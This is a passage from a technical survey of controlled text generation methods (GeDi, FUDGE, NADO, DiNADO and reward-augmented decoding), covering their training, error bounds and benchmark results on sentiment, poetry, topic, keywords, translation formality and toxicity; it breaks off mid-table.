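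With both models, DExperts continued neutral prompts positively 94.5% of the time when that was the target, against 86.0% for GeDi, and its text was more fluent by an automatic measure. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than using them to estimate a class. The comparison may favour their method somewhat, because the classifier that judged sentiment was trained on the same collection of film reviews as their expert models. However, retraining GeDi's guide model on that collection slightly lowered its results.

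### Tests from 2026

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) reached a very different ranking. They ran the published code of twelve systems on the same four sets of prompts and averaged the results of three classifiers. GeDi produced the requested sentiment 91.2% of the time and the requested topic 84.0% of the time. It was almost perfect on negative text but less reliable on positive text, the same imbalance as in the original human ratings.

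DExperts scored 50.4% on sentiment, which is about chance. This is far from the original result and suggests that the steering had almost no effect in this run. Lorandi and Belz treated each system's code as a black box with its default settings, so the cause may be the code or its configuration rather than the design.

GeDi's sentiment score also depended on which of the three classifiers scored the text, ranging from 81.0% to 97.6%. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, reached 90.7% on sentiment but only 55.6% on topics when prompted without examples. GeDi did about as well on sentiment and much better on topics with a far smaller base model, although Llama 2 is now several generations old.

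GeDi did much worse on attributes that are harder to define. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in a version without instruction training. Each task had three target levels, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results:

| Method | Correct reading level | Correct politeness level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 37.1% | 56.7% |
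| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% |

An and colleagues' method, SWAI, uses word counts to find words that are unusually common in texts of each level, then adds a fixed bonus to those words when the base model already ranks them among its likelier choices. It uses no trained guide. The same team designed SWAI and ran its competitors, so its margin may partly reflect better tuning. Still, GeDi was barely above chance on reading level and did worse than a plain prompt on politeness, where its text was also much less fluent by an automatic measure. GeDi's strong results on sentiment and topic do not necessarily carry over to other attributes.

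## FUDGE: a classifier that predicts from a partial text how the finished text will turn out

FUDGE, short for "Future Discriminators for Generation", steers generation with a classifier, whereas GeDi compares two runs of a small language model. The classifier takes an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. FUDGE can therefore use this estimate directly in the Bayes formula, without GeDi's length normalization or its exponent of 30. The classifier needs special training, because ordinary classifiers are trained on complete texts and may be of little use on half a sentence.

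### Training on every prefix

Yang and Klein start with labelled texts and turn each one into many training examples, one for every prefix. Each example carries the label of the whole text. In the instructions for their code, Yang and Klein use the example of a positive review, "This movie is great!":

| Training input | Label |
|---|---|
| This | positive |
| This movie | positive |
| This movie is | positive |
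| This movie is great! | positive |

The first three inputs contain no opinion. Another review may also begin "This movie is" and go on to "dull", so the same input turns up with the opposite label. The classifier can't match both labels, and the best it can do is learn how often each one occurs. Suppose 60 of the 100 training texts that begin this way are positive. If the classifier gives the positive label a probability of q, its total loss on those examples is

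−60 · log q − 40 · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Training thus pushes the classifier's output towards the share of texts with this beginning that turn out positive, which is a forecast. Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so for those the classifier has to generalize from similar ones. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, point out that forecasting is a very different task from classifying finished text, which rules out off-the-shelf classifiers.

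If the training texts are samples from the base model, the classifier learns to estimate the satisfaction probability. Yang and Klein came close to this in their poetry and topic experiments, where they trained the classifiers on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, the model they steered. For formality, they used an existing collection of labelled sentences instead, so that classifier's predictions, like GeDi's, may not match what the base model would write.

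### How the forecast changes the choice of words

One output from the poetry experiment shows what looking ahead can do. FUDGE had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "I fear" by writing a second line of exactly ten syllables that ended in a rhyme for "fear". It wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear."

After "That's", the line has seven syllables. "Clear" rhymes and would make sense as the next word, but it would leave two syllables to fill and another rhyme to find. A classifier that scored only the next word would still score it highly. "Pretty" doesn't provide the rhyme, but it fills two syllables and leaves the tenth for "clear". The rhyme classifier receives the number of syllables left as an input, so it can score "clear" low as the eighth syllable and high as the tenth.

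Yang and Klein give a similar example from their topic experiment. When steering towards the topic of space, FUDGE generated "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was. Both examples are hand-picked, and GPT-2 might have produced "pretty" or "ship" without any help, so the success rates below are better evidence that the classifier's predictions work.

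### One decoding step

To choose each token, the program does the following:

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution, and the program keeps the 200 most probable tokens.
2. It appends each of the 200 to the prefix and runs the classifier on every resulting text.
3. It multiplies each token's base probability by the classifier's score and rescales the products to sum to one. In practice, the program adds logarithms, which is numerically safer.
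4. It picks a token by an ordinary decoding rule. Yang and Klein sampled from the ten best tokens for poetry and topics, and took the single best one for translation.

The first step saves time. With GPT-2, it cuts the number of classifier evaluations by a factor of about 250. The classifiers are also small. Most are LSTMs with three layers of 300 units. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text one token at a time.

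Pruning gives any token outside the base model's top 200 a probability of zero, however well it suits the constraint. If the only usable rhyme is the base model's 201st choice, FUDGE can't write it. In the topic experiment, keeping 100, 200 or 400 tokens gave success scores of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61, so most of the useful words were already among the 200 most likely. This may not hold for rare rhymes, and Yang and Klein did not repeat the test on poetry. They name pruning and errors in the classifier's estimates as reasons why FUDGE cannot guarantee compliance.

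Other designs avoid running the classifier repeatedly. *ECO Decoding* (2025) describes Director, a 2022 system by Arora and colleagues that adds a second output layer to the language model. This layer scores the whole vocabulary at once from internal states the model has already computed.

FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities. PPLM also needs gradients, which OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did not provide at the time.

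### Completing Shakespeare's couplets

Each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets ends in a couplet. Yang and Klein gave each system the first line of that couplet and asked for the second. A rule-based checker accepted a line only if it met three conditions:

- **Metre:** the line has ten syllables, and every second one can carry a stress.
- **Rhyme:** its last word is a perfect rhyme for the last word of the first line.
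- **Sentence end:** it finishes with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

The checker looked up stresses and rhymes in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a standard list of modern pronunciations. A line that reached an eleventh syllable failed automatically.

FUDGE used a separate classifier for each condition and added their log-probabilities, which assumes that the three conditions are roughly independent. The training examples were passages of about 10 to 30 syllables from GPT-2's 10 million texts, with up to ten syllables cut off the end. The metre classifier predicted from the remaining text whether the full passage would scan, the rhyme classifier predicted the sound of the full passage's last word, and the third classifier predicted whether that word would end a sentence. The training texts contained almost no correct couplets, so FUDGE first combined the three conditions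 when it was tested.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on similar passages, each with a tag for its metre, rhyme sound and sentence ending. Another language model measured perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a text is to that model:

| System | Success rate | Grammar score (0 to 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
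| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE completed about 68 couplets correctly, twice as many as the fine-tuned model, and the difference is too large to be chance. Its text was less fluent than unsteered GPT-2's. PPLM completed none correctly, which Yang and Klein attributed to its very poor classifiers for metre and rhyme. The input to those classifiers is GPT-2's last hidden layer, which may not hold the information in a usable form, while FUDGE's classifiers use the text itself.

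The checker is so narrow that it rejected more than half of Shakespeare's real endings (he scored 0.45), mostly for small departures from its definitions. One rejected ending rhymes "one" with "alone", which is not a perfect rhyme today, and scans only if "flattery" is read as two syllables. About a fifth of Shakespeare's lines also contain a word missing from the dictionary, so they failed the metre test whatever their rhythm.

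The checker can also be too lenient. It doesn't test meaning, and it accepts any stressed one-syllable word in an unstressed position, so any sequence of ten such words passes the metre test. FUDGE wrote "(I will be here to see her) let my sweet." to rhyme with "meet", and the line fits all three rules but makes little sense. FUDGE's near-tie with Shakespeare is therefore no evidence about the quality of its verse, and Yang and Klein describe the comparison as whimsical.

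Most of FUDGE's failures either missed the rhyme or did not end a sentence on the tenth syllable. One attempt, "would you still have loved that child for that? I'm", reached its tenth syllable in the middle of a sentence. Some failures were unavoidable. For example, one of Shakespeare's first lines ends in "prognosticate", which is not in the dictionary, so no second line could have passed.

### Why the researchers did not enforce the rules directly

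Yang and Klein acknowledge that a system like the poetry generator Hafez, which enforces metre and rhyme at every word, could reach a perfect success rate on this task. Such a system relies on the constraint being *prefix-checkable*, meaning that the program can always succeed by never choosing a word that immediately breaks a rule. For example, a word with the wrong stress breaks the metre as soon as it is added, so the program can rule it out.

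Many attributes cannot be enforced word by word. No single word puts a text permanently off topic, and a translation can still turn out formal after one casual phrase. FUDGE was designed to work for topic and formality too, so neither it nor the systems it was compared with used word-by-word enforcement. Couplets were a convenient test because a program can check them, but FUDGE would have been the wrong tool for anyone who only wanted couplets.

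*Chandomitra* (2025) tests a translation model with constrained decoding on Sanskrit verse in a classical metre of 32 syllables. The model's verses were metrically valid 99.86% of the time, compared with 57.42% for a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model and 31.24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, human judges found the verse of another fine-tuned model more poetic.

Newer language models have also become better at rhyming without a guide. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family to complete 985 couplets, and the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. This test was easier than the Shakespeare task because it ignored metre and sentence endings. The researchers also examined the models' internal states and found that the models often choose a rhyme in advance, but that this choice seldom shapes the rest of the line the way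 "pretty" did.

### Staying on topic

The topic experiment covered space, politics, the military, law, science, religion and computers, each defined by a list of words. Each system generated three 80-token passages for every combination of topic and opening, using 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused on", for a total of 420 passages per system.

FUDGE's classifier takes a prefix and one word from the list and predicts whether that word will appear later in the text. Requiring the whole list would be absurd, since a passage about space need not mention comets, asteroids and starships. The researchers instead imagined picking four words at random from a list of N and requiring only those. On average, this adds the following to the logit of each candidate token w:

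(4/N) · Σ log P(listed word appears later | prefix + w)

The space list has 18 words, so each one gets a weight of about 0.22.

Counting words from the list would reward a system for repeating it. Yang and Klein therefore built a second list of related words that the systems never saw, and counted how many different ones appeared in each passage. They also had crowdworkers compare FUDGE with each of the other systems and mark which passages were on topic:

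| System | Unseen topic words per passage | Judged on topic | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.22 | 16% | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 24% | 0.74 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 49% | 0.59 |
| PPLM, one sample | 0.48 | 45% | 0.78 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 74% to 78% | 0.79 |

Weighted decoding is the most informative comparison because it used the same word lists as FUDGE but applied them only to the next token. FUDGE's passages contained four times as many unseen topic words and were far more grammatical. FUDGE's lead over PPLM on unseen words was modest (p = 0.04), but human evaluators clearly preferred it, and it generated all 420 passages in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

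The unseen-word count is a rough measure because the researchers chose the words automatically by similarity. The space list, for example, included "actress", presumably because of "star". Human judges found about a quarter of FUDGE's passages off topic. One passage meant to be about space described using a laser to kill cells.

Steering harder produced more topic words but somewhat less fluent text. Requiring eight words instead of four raised the topic-word count from 0.59 to 0.76, but it also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5 and lowered the grammar score from 0.79 to 0.74.

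### More formal translations

In the last experiment, FUDGE steered a Spanish-to-English translation model towards formal English. The Spanish texts were phone transcripts full of hesitations and repetitions. FUDGE's classifier was trained on English sentences about entertainment and music, and a separate classifier, trained on sentences about family and relationships, scored the formality of the translations. FUDGE's classifier took only the English as input and scored only its style, so keeping the meaning of the Spanish depended on the translation model.

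The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human reference translations, in this case fluent and fairly formal ones. The researchers tested the translation model both as published and after fine-tuning on the informal conversations. They also tried a pipeline in which a second model rewrote the finished translation in a formal style:

| System | BLEU, as published | Formality, as published | BLEU, fine-tuned | Formality, fine-tuned |
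|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 0.45 | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 | 22.18 | 0.48 |
| Translation, then rewriting | 7.87 | 0.96 | 9.63 | 0.97 |

FUDGE made the translations slightly more formal without harming their accuracy. The rewriting model made nearly everything formal but lost much of the meaning. In one case, it turned a remark that something was "a little hard" into three sentences, the last being "I'm not sure." FUDGE changed "hard" to "difficult" and left the rest alone. Many of FUDGE's other edits only corrected capitalization or punctuation.

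A formality score of about 0.5 is a weak result for a user who needs formal text. Yang and Klein could have steered harder by multiplying the guide's scores by a constant, much as GeDi's exponent does, but they chose not to because that would depart from Bayes' rule.

### FUDGE on newer models

Later researchers have been more willing to turn up the strength. Jin and colleagues used FUDGE to make a chatbot speak simpler Japanese for beginners. The base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, and the guide predicted the difficulty level of a sentence from its prefix. The guide's scores had four times the weight of the base model's, and only the 50 likeliest tokens were eligible. Six students talked to each version of the chatbot and marked the replies they understood:

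| Method | Replies understood |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% |
| Detailed prompt with example dialogue and word list | 58.3% |
| Simplest of five replies | 58.3% |
| FUDGE | 83.3% |

The students also found FUDGE's replies more natural than those from either prompt. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, but FUDGE's lead is large. The prompted versions drifted back towards difficult language as the conversation went on, but FUDGE did not, probably because the guide acts on every token. In the researchers' own tests, fluency fell sharply when the guide's share of the total weight went above 0.9.

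*Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (Glandorf, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses FUDGE in an English tutor built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The tutor had to use between one and six chosen grammar points in a single reply. For each candidate token, this version of FUDGE uses only the classifier whose score the token raises most, rather than adding up all the classifiers' scores, so that the program works on one grammar point at a time. FUDGE produced 59.3% of the requested forms, compared with 43.2% for a prompt alone. With six requests per reply, the figures were 53.8% and 32.3%.

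*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* compares the same FUDGE outputs with a method that writes up to 32 replies in parallel and regularly replaces unpromising ones with copies of better ones. A different judge scored FUDGE at 69.1% and the parallel method at 78.1%. FUDGE writes only one reply, so it can't undo an early word that made a later requirement hard to meet. On a related task with one grammar point per request, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 succeeded about 94% to 97% of the time with only a prompt.

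## NADO: learning token-level guidance from the base model's own samples

NADO, short for "NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle", trains its guide on texts generated by the base model and labelled by a checker. The guide makes the same kind of prediction as FUDGE's classifier, and NADO uses it in the same Bayes formula. Meng and colleagues also added a penalty for inconsistent predictions and proved a limit on how far errors in the guide can move the output from the target distribution.

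### The training loop

For the keyword task, training works as follows:

1. The program picks a set of keywords, such as "car", "snow" and "drive".
2. The base model writes 32 texts for that set.
3. The checker labels each text 1 if it contains all the keywords and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The guide reads each text and makes a prediction at every prefix. Training moves all of these predictions towards the label of the whole text.

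As with FUDGE, this pulls each prefix's score towards the fraction of texts starting with that prefix that satisfy the constraint. Because the base model generated the texts, this fraction estimates the satisfaction probability. The guide also takes the keywords as input, so one guide can work for many keyword sets.

The base model generated these texts with top-p sampling at p = 0.8, which leaves out its less probable tokens. The guide therefore learned the probabilities of satisfying the constraint under this slightly narrower distribution rather than the base model's full one.

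At generation time, the guide scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass, instead of running once per candidate as FUDGE's classifier does. Meng and colleagues estimate that steering takes at most twice as long as running the base model alone, because the guide is usually much smaller. In the keyword experiments, a four-layer guide steered GPT-2 Large.

### Why the source of the training texts matters

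In the earlier two-word example, the base model complies 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. Suppose a guide is trained on outside texts that comply 30% of the time after either word. The guide can be perfectly accurate on those texts and still score A and B equally. The guided model would then start 90% of its outputs with A, compared with 15.3% under the target distribution.

Meng and colleagues criticize FUDGE for this *distribution mismatch*. The Bayes formula multiplies the probability of a token by the probability that the text will comply, and the result is correct only if both probabilities refer to the same distribution of text. When FUDGE is trained on outside data, the first probability comes from the base model, but the second is estimated from text that the base model didn't write.

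The objection applies to FUDGE's formality experiment, but much less to its poetry and topic experiments, where the classifiers were trained on text that GPT-2 generated. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that FUDGE's training method aims at the correct values when the training texts come from the base model, so the mismatch is a fault of the data rather than of FUDGE's design.

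A mismatch may also do little harm when two models are similar. Mudgal and colleagues trained guides for the smallest version of PaLM 2, a 2023 family of Google models, and used them on larger versions without retraining. One guide favoured long replies and the other helpful and harmless ones. Both worked about as well as the strongest alternative, which generates several complete replies and keeps the one with the highest score. All the models came from one family, so the result is weaker evidence about guides trained on human writing.

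### The loss and the consistency penalty

Write R(prefix) for the guide's estimate and C for the checker's label, 1 or 0. The main part of the loss is

L_CE = − Σ [ C · log R(prefix) + (1 − C) · log(1 − R(prefix)) ]

where the sum runs over all prefixes of a text. This is the same loss as FUDGE's, so with samples from the base model it is lowest on average when R equals the satisfaction probability.

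The second part penalises violations of the consistency equation, which requires the score of a prefix to equal the weighted average of the scores one token later:

L_reg = Σ f( Σ p(w | prefix) · R(prefix + w), R(prefix) )

f(a, b) = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The function f(a, b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Suppose the base model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the guide scores them 0.02 and 0.6. The average score, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.078. A score of 0.05 for the prefix would give a penalty of about 0.007, and a score of 0.078 would give no penalty.

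The total loss is L_CE + λ · L_reg. Meng and colleagues set λ to 1 for keywords and 0.1 for translation. The penalty would be useless on its own, because a guide that scored every text 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but provide no guidance.

### Constraints that the base model rarely meets

If only one text in a thousand complies, a batch of 32 samples has a 97% chance of containing no complying text. Almost all of the guide's training examples are then failures, so it learns to predict failure everywhere.

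Meng and colleagues deal with this through *importance sampling*. A partly trained guide steers the base model while it writes the training texts, so more of them comply. Training on these texts directly would make success look too easy, so the program weights each text's loss by

base model's probability of the text / steered model's probability of the text

A text that steering has made 50 times as likely counts one-fiftieth as much in the loss. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on unsteered samples, but the steered samples include enough successes for the guide to learn what leads to them.

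Importance sampling needs a guide that already works to some extent. To get one, the researchers first ran a *warm-up*, which trains the guide so that the steered model assigns high probability to example texts known to meet the constraints. These examples came from the task's training data, so the hardest version of the task depended on text beyond the base model's own samples.

In translation, by contrast, the samples varied too little. The base model often translated a Spanish sentence the same way in all eight samples. The researchers therefore also tried sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities and makes unusual choices more common. They again weighted the loss to compensate.

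### What the error bounds promise

Suppose that every estimate is within a factor d of the true satisfaction probability. With d = 1.1, for example, the guide could score a true value of 0.5 anywhere from about 0.455 to 0.55. Let p\* be the target distribution, q the distribution of the steered output and L the number of tokens in a text. Meng and colleagues prove that

- KL(p\*‖q) < 2 · log d if the estimates satisfy the consistency equation;
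- KL(p\*‖q) < (2L + 2) · log d if they may not.

If the estimated scores are consistent, those of intermediate prefixes cancel, as exact values do, so only the errors at the start and end of the text remain. If they are inconsistent, the resulting probabilities don't sum to one, and the program has to rescale them at every step. Each rescaling can introduce an error of up to d², and these errors multiply together.

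The paper states these bounds as distances, but they also imply a minimum compliance rate. Suppose a share c of the steered output complies. The distance KL(p\*‖q) is smallest when those texts appear in the same proportions as in the target distribution, and it then equals −log c. The distance can therefore never be less than −log c, which means that

c ≥ exp(−KL(p\*‖q))

Substituting the two bounds gives a minimum of 1/d² for consistent estimates and 1/d^(2L+2) for inconsistent ones. For a text of 30 tokens, this works out as follows:

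| Largest error factor d | Minimum compliance, consistent | Minimum compliance, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| 1.1 | 82.6% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 44.4% | practically 0% |

These figures are minimums, and actual compliance can be much higher. The result for consistent estimates does not depend on the length of the text, but guaranteeing that 999 outputs in 1,000 comply would still require d to be as low as about 1.0005.

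NADO's training penalises inconsistency but does not rule it out, so the better bound, which assumes consistency, does not strictly apply to a real guide. The assumption about d also fails for prefixes that can no longer lead to a complying text, because their true satisfaction probability is zero and no positive score is within a factor of 1.1 of zero. This failure does not affect the better bound, whose proof uses only the estimates for the empty prefix and for finished texts that comply. The other bound must also assume that tokens leading to such prefixes have scores too small to distort the rescaling.

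*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how small errors add up. A base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the constraint forbids *c*. The guide is exact except that it overrates every permitted text ending in *a*, say by 10%. Each step then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, while chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than 100. Every text still complies, but the output hardly overlaps with the target distribution.

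Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, in a more general setting, that consistent estimates prevent errors from growing with length. They note that fitting a guide to sampled outcomes does not ensure that its estimates are consistent. This applies to FUDGE, which is trained without a consistency penalty.

Their experiments suggest another remedy, which is to let the program delete tokens. They trained a small language model on strings of balanced brackets and gave it an unusual opening that it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. They then trained a guide on 10,000 of the model's own completions, without a consistency penalty:

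| Method | Correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 17 |
| Guide, token by token | 58.0% | 17 |
| Guide, with deletion | 93.2% | 393 |
| Guide, with deletion and momentum | 96.4% | 78 |

At each move, the program compares the guide's score for the current text with the average score of its one-token extensions. If the two are equal, as the consistency equation requires, the program is equally likely to add a token or delete one. If the extensions score lower, it is more likely to delete. The version with momentum changes direction less often, which avoids most of the extra steps. In this test, the guide contained enough information for over 90% accuracy, but choosing tokens without ever revising them left much of that information unused.

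### The keyword experiments

Meng and colleagues tested keyword constraints on CommonGen, the source of the earlier example with "car", "snow" and "drive". Its training data has 32,651 keyword sets with 67,389 matching sentences. They steered two versions of GPT-2 Large. One was trained to write a sentence from the keywords. The other was trained to imitate only the general style of the sentences and was never given the keywords, so all information about them had to come from the guide.

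Coverage is the average share of required keywords that appear in an output, and BLEU measures overlap with human-written sentences:

| System | Coverage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Base model sees keywords | 87.0% | 23.5 |
| … with warm-up only | 90.2% | 24.8 |
| … with NADO | 97.1% | 30.8 |
| Base model does not see keywords | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| … with warm-up only | 79.7% | 20.9 |
| … with warm-up and NADO | 96.1% | 26.2 |

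When the base model's input included the keywords, NADO eliminated more than three-quarters of the omissions and brought the text closer to what people had written. Given "look", "forward", "discuss" and "NeurIPS" (an AI conference), the base model wrote "Football player and forward discuss a look at the move." With NADO, it wrote "We look forward to meeting and discussing the future of NeurIPS."

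Most of the rise in coverage from 8.5% to 96.1% came from the warm-up, which trained the guide on example sentences and brought coverage to 79.7%. NADO's own training then removed about four-fifths of the remaining omissions.

Coverage is more forgiving than the constraint itself, since a sentence with three of its four keywords scores 75% although it fails the checker.

Human raters scored sentences from 1 to 3 for how well they combined the keywords into a plausible scenario. The base model averaged 2.37, NADO 2.47 and human-written sentences 2.56, so NADO closed about half the gap. The quality of the base model evidently limits what the guide can achieve. With a smaller GPT-2 as the base model, NADO raised coverage only from 76.8% to 85.5%, and more than 60% of the omissions remained.

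Without the consistency penalty, text quality fell when the guide trained for many epochs (passes through the data) and began to overfit, but keyword control held up. Adding the penalty made quality much more stable. In this experiment, the penalty mainly helped text quality rather than compliance, which the bounds alone would not suggest.

The researchers also tested NADO on a stricter task, where keywords had to appear in a fixed order and exact form. NADO raised coverage from 91.2% to 96.7% on restaurant and business reviews with seven keywords, and from 74.0% to 91.9% on news with four. InsNet, a model that starts from the keywords and inserts words around them, reached 100% on both. Its BLEU score was slightly lower than NADO's on reviews (5.8 against 6.0) and slightly higher on news (5.0 against 4.5). NADO's advantage was on CommonGen, where keywords can change their order and form.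 InsNet again covered every keyword there, but its BLEU score was only 18.7.

### Formal translation

For translation, Meng and colleagues repeated FUDGE's experiment with informal Spanish phone conversations. The checker was FUDGE's own formality classifier, which they used only to label finished translations. The guide learned from 80,000 of the base model's translations, compared with about 105,000 training sentences for FUDGE:

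| System | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, higher sampling temperature | 21.04 | 0.53 |

NADO improved BLEU by almost four points over the base model, while FUDGE improved it by one. The difference in formality was small.

Meng and colleagues attribute the better translations to the absence of distribution mismatch. That is plausible, but NADO's guide also shares the part of the translation model that processes the Spanish, so, unlike FUDGE's classifier, it can use the original meaning. A fairer test of the mismatch argument would be to train the same guide once on the base model's samples and once on FUDGE's training data.

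Some of NADO's changes were also superficial. In one case it only capitalised the first letter of "where there's trouble." In another it dropped an unfinished remark at the end of a sentence, which made the translation tidier but less complete. The NADO paper acknowledges that the guide may be steering away from words such as "uh" and "gonna" because the classifier gives low scores to them.

### DiNADO

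*On Compositionality and Improved Training of NADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines why NADO is hard to train on rare constraints. A 2024 version calls the improved method DiNADO, for "norm-disentangled" NADO.

The gradient determines how much each sample changes the guide. If the guide uses a sigmoid to turn its raw output into a probability, the gradient with respect to that output is the score minus the label, which is 0 for a failure and 1 for a success. When the guide gives a prefix a score of 0.001, a failing sample produces a gradient of 0.001 and changes almost nothing, which is the vanishing-gradient problem. A rare success produces a gradient of −0.999, nearly a thousand times as large in magnitude, so training alternates between long periods of little change and sudden jumps.

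Lu and colleagues put a lower bound on this noise, measured as the variance of the gradient with respect to the score. If a share μ of samples contradict a confident guide, for example by complying when its score is below δ, the variance is at least μ/δ² − α², where α bounds the size of the average gradient. For a given μ, halving δ quadruples the first term.

They also found that the warm-up cannot ensure that the guide's scores are at the right level. It evaluates the guide only by the steered text, and multiplying all the scores by the same constant leaves that text unchanged, because the constant cancels when the program rescales the probabilities.

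DiNADO separates that level from the comparison between tokens:

R(prefix + w) = β(prefix) · r(w | prefix)

The values of r sum to one over the vocabulary and give the candidate tokens' relative scores. Multiplying them by β gives the actual scores. In the two-word example, scores of 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B give β = 0.51 and r values of about 0.02 and 0.98. Only r affects generation, since β is the same for every candidate, so the warm-up can train r without changing β.

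The paper tests three versions:

- **DiNADO-Hard** calculates β from the previous step so that the consistency equation always holds exactly.
- **DiNADO-Soft** has the guide predict β and keeps NADO's consistency penalty.
- **DiNADO-Merge** fine-tunes a copy of the base model and obtains r by comparing the copy's probabilities with the original's. After training, the copy can generate text without a guide.

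On CommonGen, with GPT-2 Large as the base model and a smaller GPT-2 as the guide where one was needed, the results were:

| Method | Coverage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| NADO | 97.6% | 30.8 |
| DiNADO-Hard | 97.7% | 28.9 |
| DiNADO-Soft | 98.6% | 31.6 |
| DiNADO-Merge, without reranking | 98.4% | 32.3 |

DiNADO-Soft reduced the share of missing keywords from 2.4% to 1.4%. In the translation task, with GPT-2 Large in place of the translation model, it raised formality from 0.53 to 0.59 and BLEU from 20.76 to 21.06. DiNADO-Merge did slightly better on translation, but it changes the base model, and the main advantage of a guide is that it doesn't have to.

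DiNADO-Hard has the exact consistency that the stronger bound requires, but it produced worse text than NADO. Lu and colleagues explain that an error in the first β affects every later step. If that value is too high, some later scores can rise above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The bound also requires accurate estimates, and enforcing exact consistency seems to have made accuracy harder to learn.

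The clearest gain was in the number of samples needed. Random samples often repeat the most probable texts and give a poor picture of the rest. DiNADO can instead collect different texts and weight each one by the probability the base model gives it. Coverage then depended much less on the number of samples per keyword set:

| Samples per keyword set | NADO | DiNADO-Soft with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
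| 2 | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 8 | 91.3% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| 64 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

With four samples, DiNADO-Soft came within a percentage point of NADO's result with 32. Without the reweighting, it reached 92.7%, also with four samples, so both the new formula and the better use of samples contributed.

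## Guides trained on human preferences instead of a single attribute

People judge a chatbot's answer on many qualities at once, such as correctness, usefulness and safety, and a single attribute label does not cover them all. Developers therefore ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, then train a *reward model* to give the preferred answer a higher number, called its reward. They usually then fine-tune the language model to produce answers with high rewards, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A guide can instead use the reward to steer the base model without changing its weights, by multiplying each token's probability by the exponential of a predicted reward.

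### Where the exponential comes from

A model trained only to maximise reward would drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write r(x) for the reward of a finished answer x. The goal is the distribution q that maximises

β · (average of r(x) under q) − KL(q‖p)

where β sets how much reward counts against the penalty. Now define

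q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(β · r(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(β · r(x)) over all answers. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the goal gives

log Z − KL(q‖q\*)

By the same argument as for the target distribution, q\* is the unique best choice. It would be the target distribution for a hard constraint if complying texts had a reward of 0 and violating texts a reward of minus infinity. But real reward models give finite rewards, so every answer the base model can produce keeps some probability. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and its reward is 5 points below that of the other answers. With β = 1, the harmful answer still appears about once in 1,300 attempts.

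Sampling from q\* token by token would require the average of exp(β · r) over every way the base model might finish the answer. This average is as hard to compute as the satisfaction probability, so each design replaces it with something easier.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses the smallest GPT-2 as the guide, modified to output one score between 0 and 1. Like FUDGE's classifier, the guide learns to predict the score of the whole text from every prefix. Errors on longer prefixes count more in training, so in a 20-token text the last prediction has 20 times the weight of the first. Generation follows FUDGE's steps, except that the program keeps only the 20 or 50 most probable tokens and multiplies each one's probability by exp(β · score).

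The guide processes text from left to right and stores its earlier computations, so it processes only one new token for each candidate. With 20 candidates, steering adds about 3% to the computation of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, but more than triples that of GPT-2 Large.

Deng and Raffel tested this rule on single attributes. For toxicity, they generated 25 short continuations per prompt and counted the prompts for which an automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rated at least one continuation toxic:

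| Base model | Steering | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
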